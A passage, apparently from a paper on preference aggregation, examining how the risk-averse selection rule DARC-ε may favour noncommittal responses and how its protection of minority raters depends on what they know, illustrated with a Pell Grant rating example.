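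The method could also favor bland answers. On a moral question, a response that lists several views and commits to none may get a 7 from everyone, while a well-argued position gets a 10 from some people and a 4 from others. DARC-ε is built to choose the first response whenever the two have similar average ratings. The responses it chose were about as long as the ordinary ones, but length doesn't show whether an answer is evasive. Researchers could test for this by asking people whether each answer takes a position and whether it helped them think about the question, separately from how much they liked it.

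Caution about low ratings can protect a minority, but only if its members know what they would lose. Suppose that 80% of students rate an answer that mentions the Pell Grant 6.5, and the 20% who need the grant rate it 10. If those who need the grant know about it, they may rate an answer that omits it 2, while the others rate that answer 7. With θ at 1, V is 6.7 for the answer that mentions the grant and 3.6 for the one that omits it, so the rule selects the first. If the students who need the grant have never heard of it, they may rate the answer that omits it 7, as the others do. V for that answer is then 7, so the rule selects it over the answer that mentions the grant, even though the latter has the higher average rating.
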